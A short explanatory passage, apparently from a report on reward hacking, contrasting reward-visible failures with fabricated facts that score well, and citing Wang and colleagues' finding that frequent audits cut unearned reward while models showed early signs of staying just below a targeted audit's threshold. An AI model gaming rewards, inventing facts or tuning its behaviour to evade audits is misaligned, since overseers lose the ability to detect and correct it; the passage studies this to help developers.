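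The harms also differ in how easily a developer can notice them. A developer can see from the rewards that the key collector scores less than a simple rule that ignores surplus keys. But a model that invents facts looks successful when judged by its rewards, so finding the problem takes a separate measure of quality. Wang and colleagues found that frequent audits reduced the unearned reward. They also saw an early sign that models learn to stay just below the threshold at which a targeted audit would catch them.
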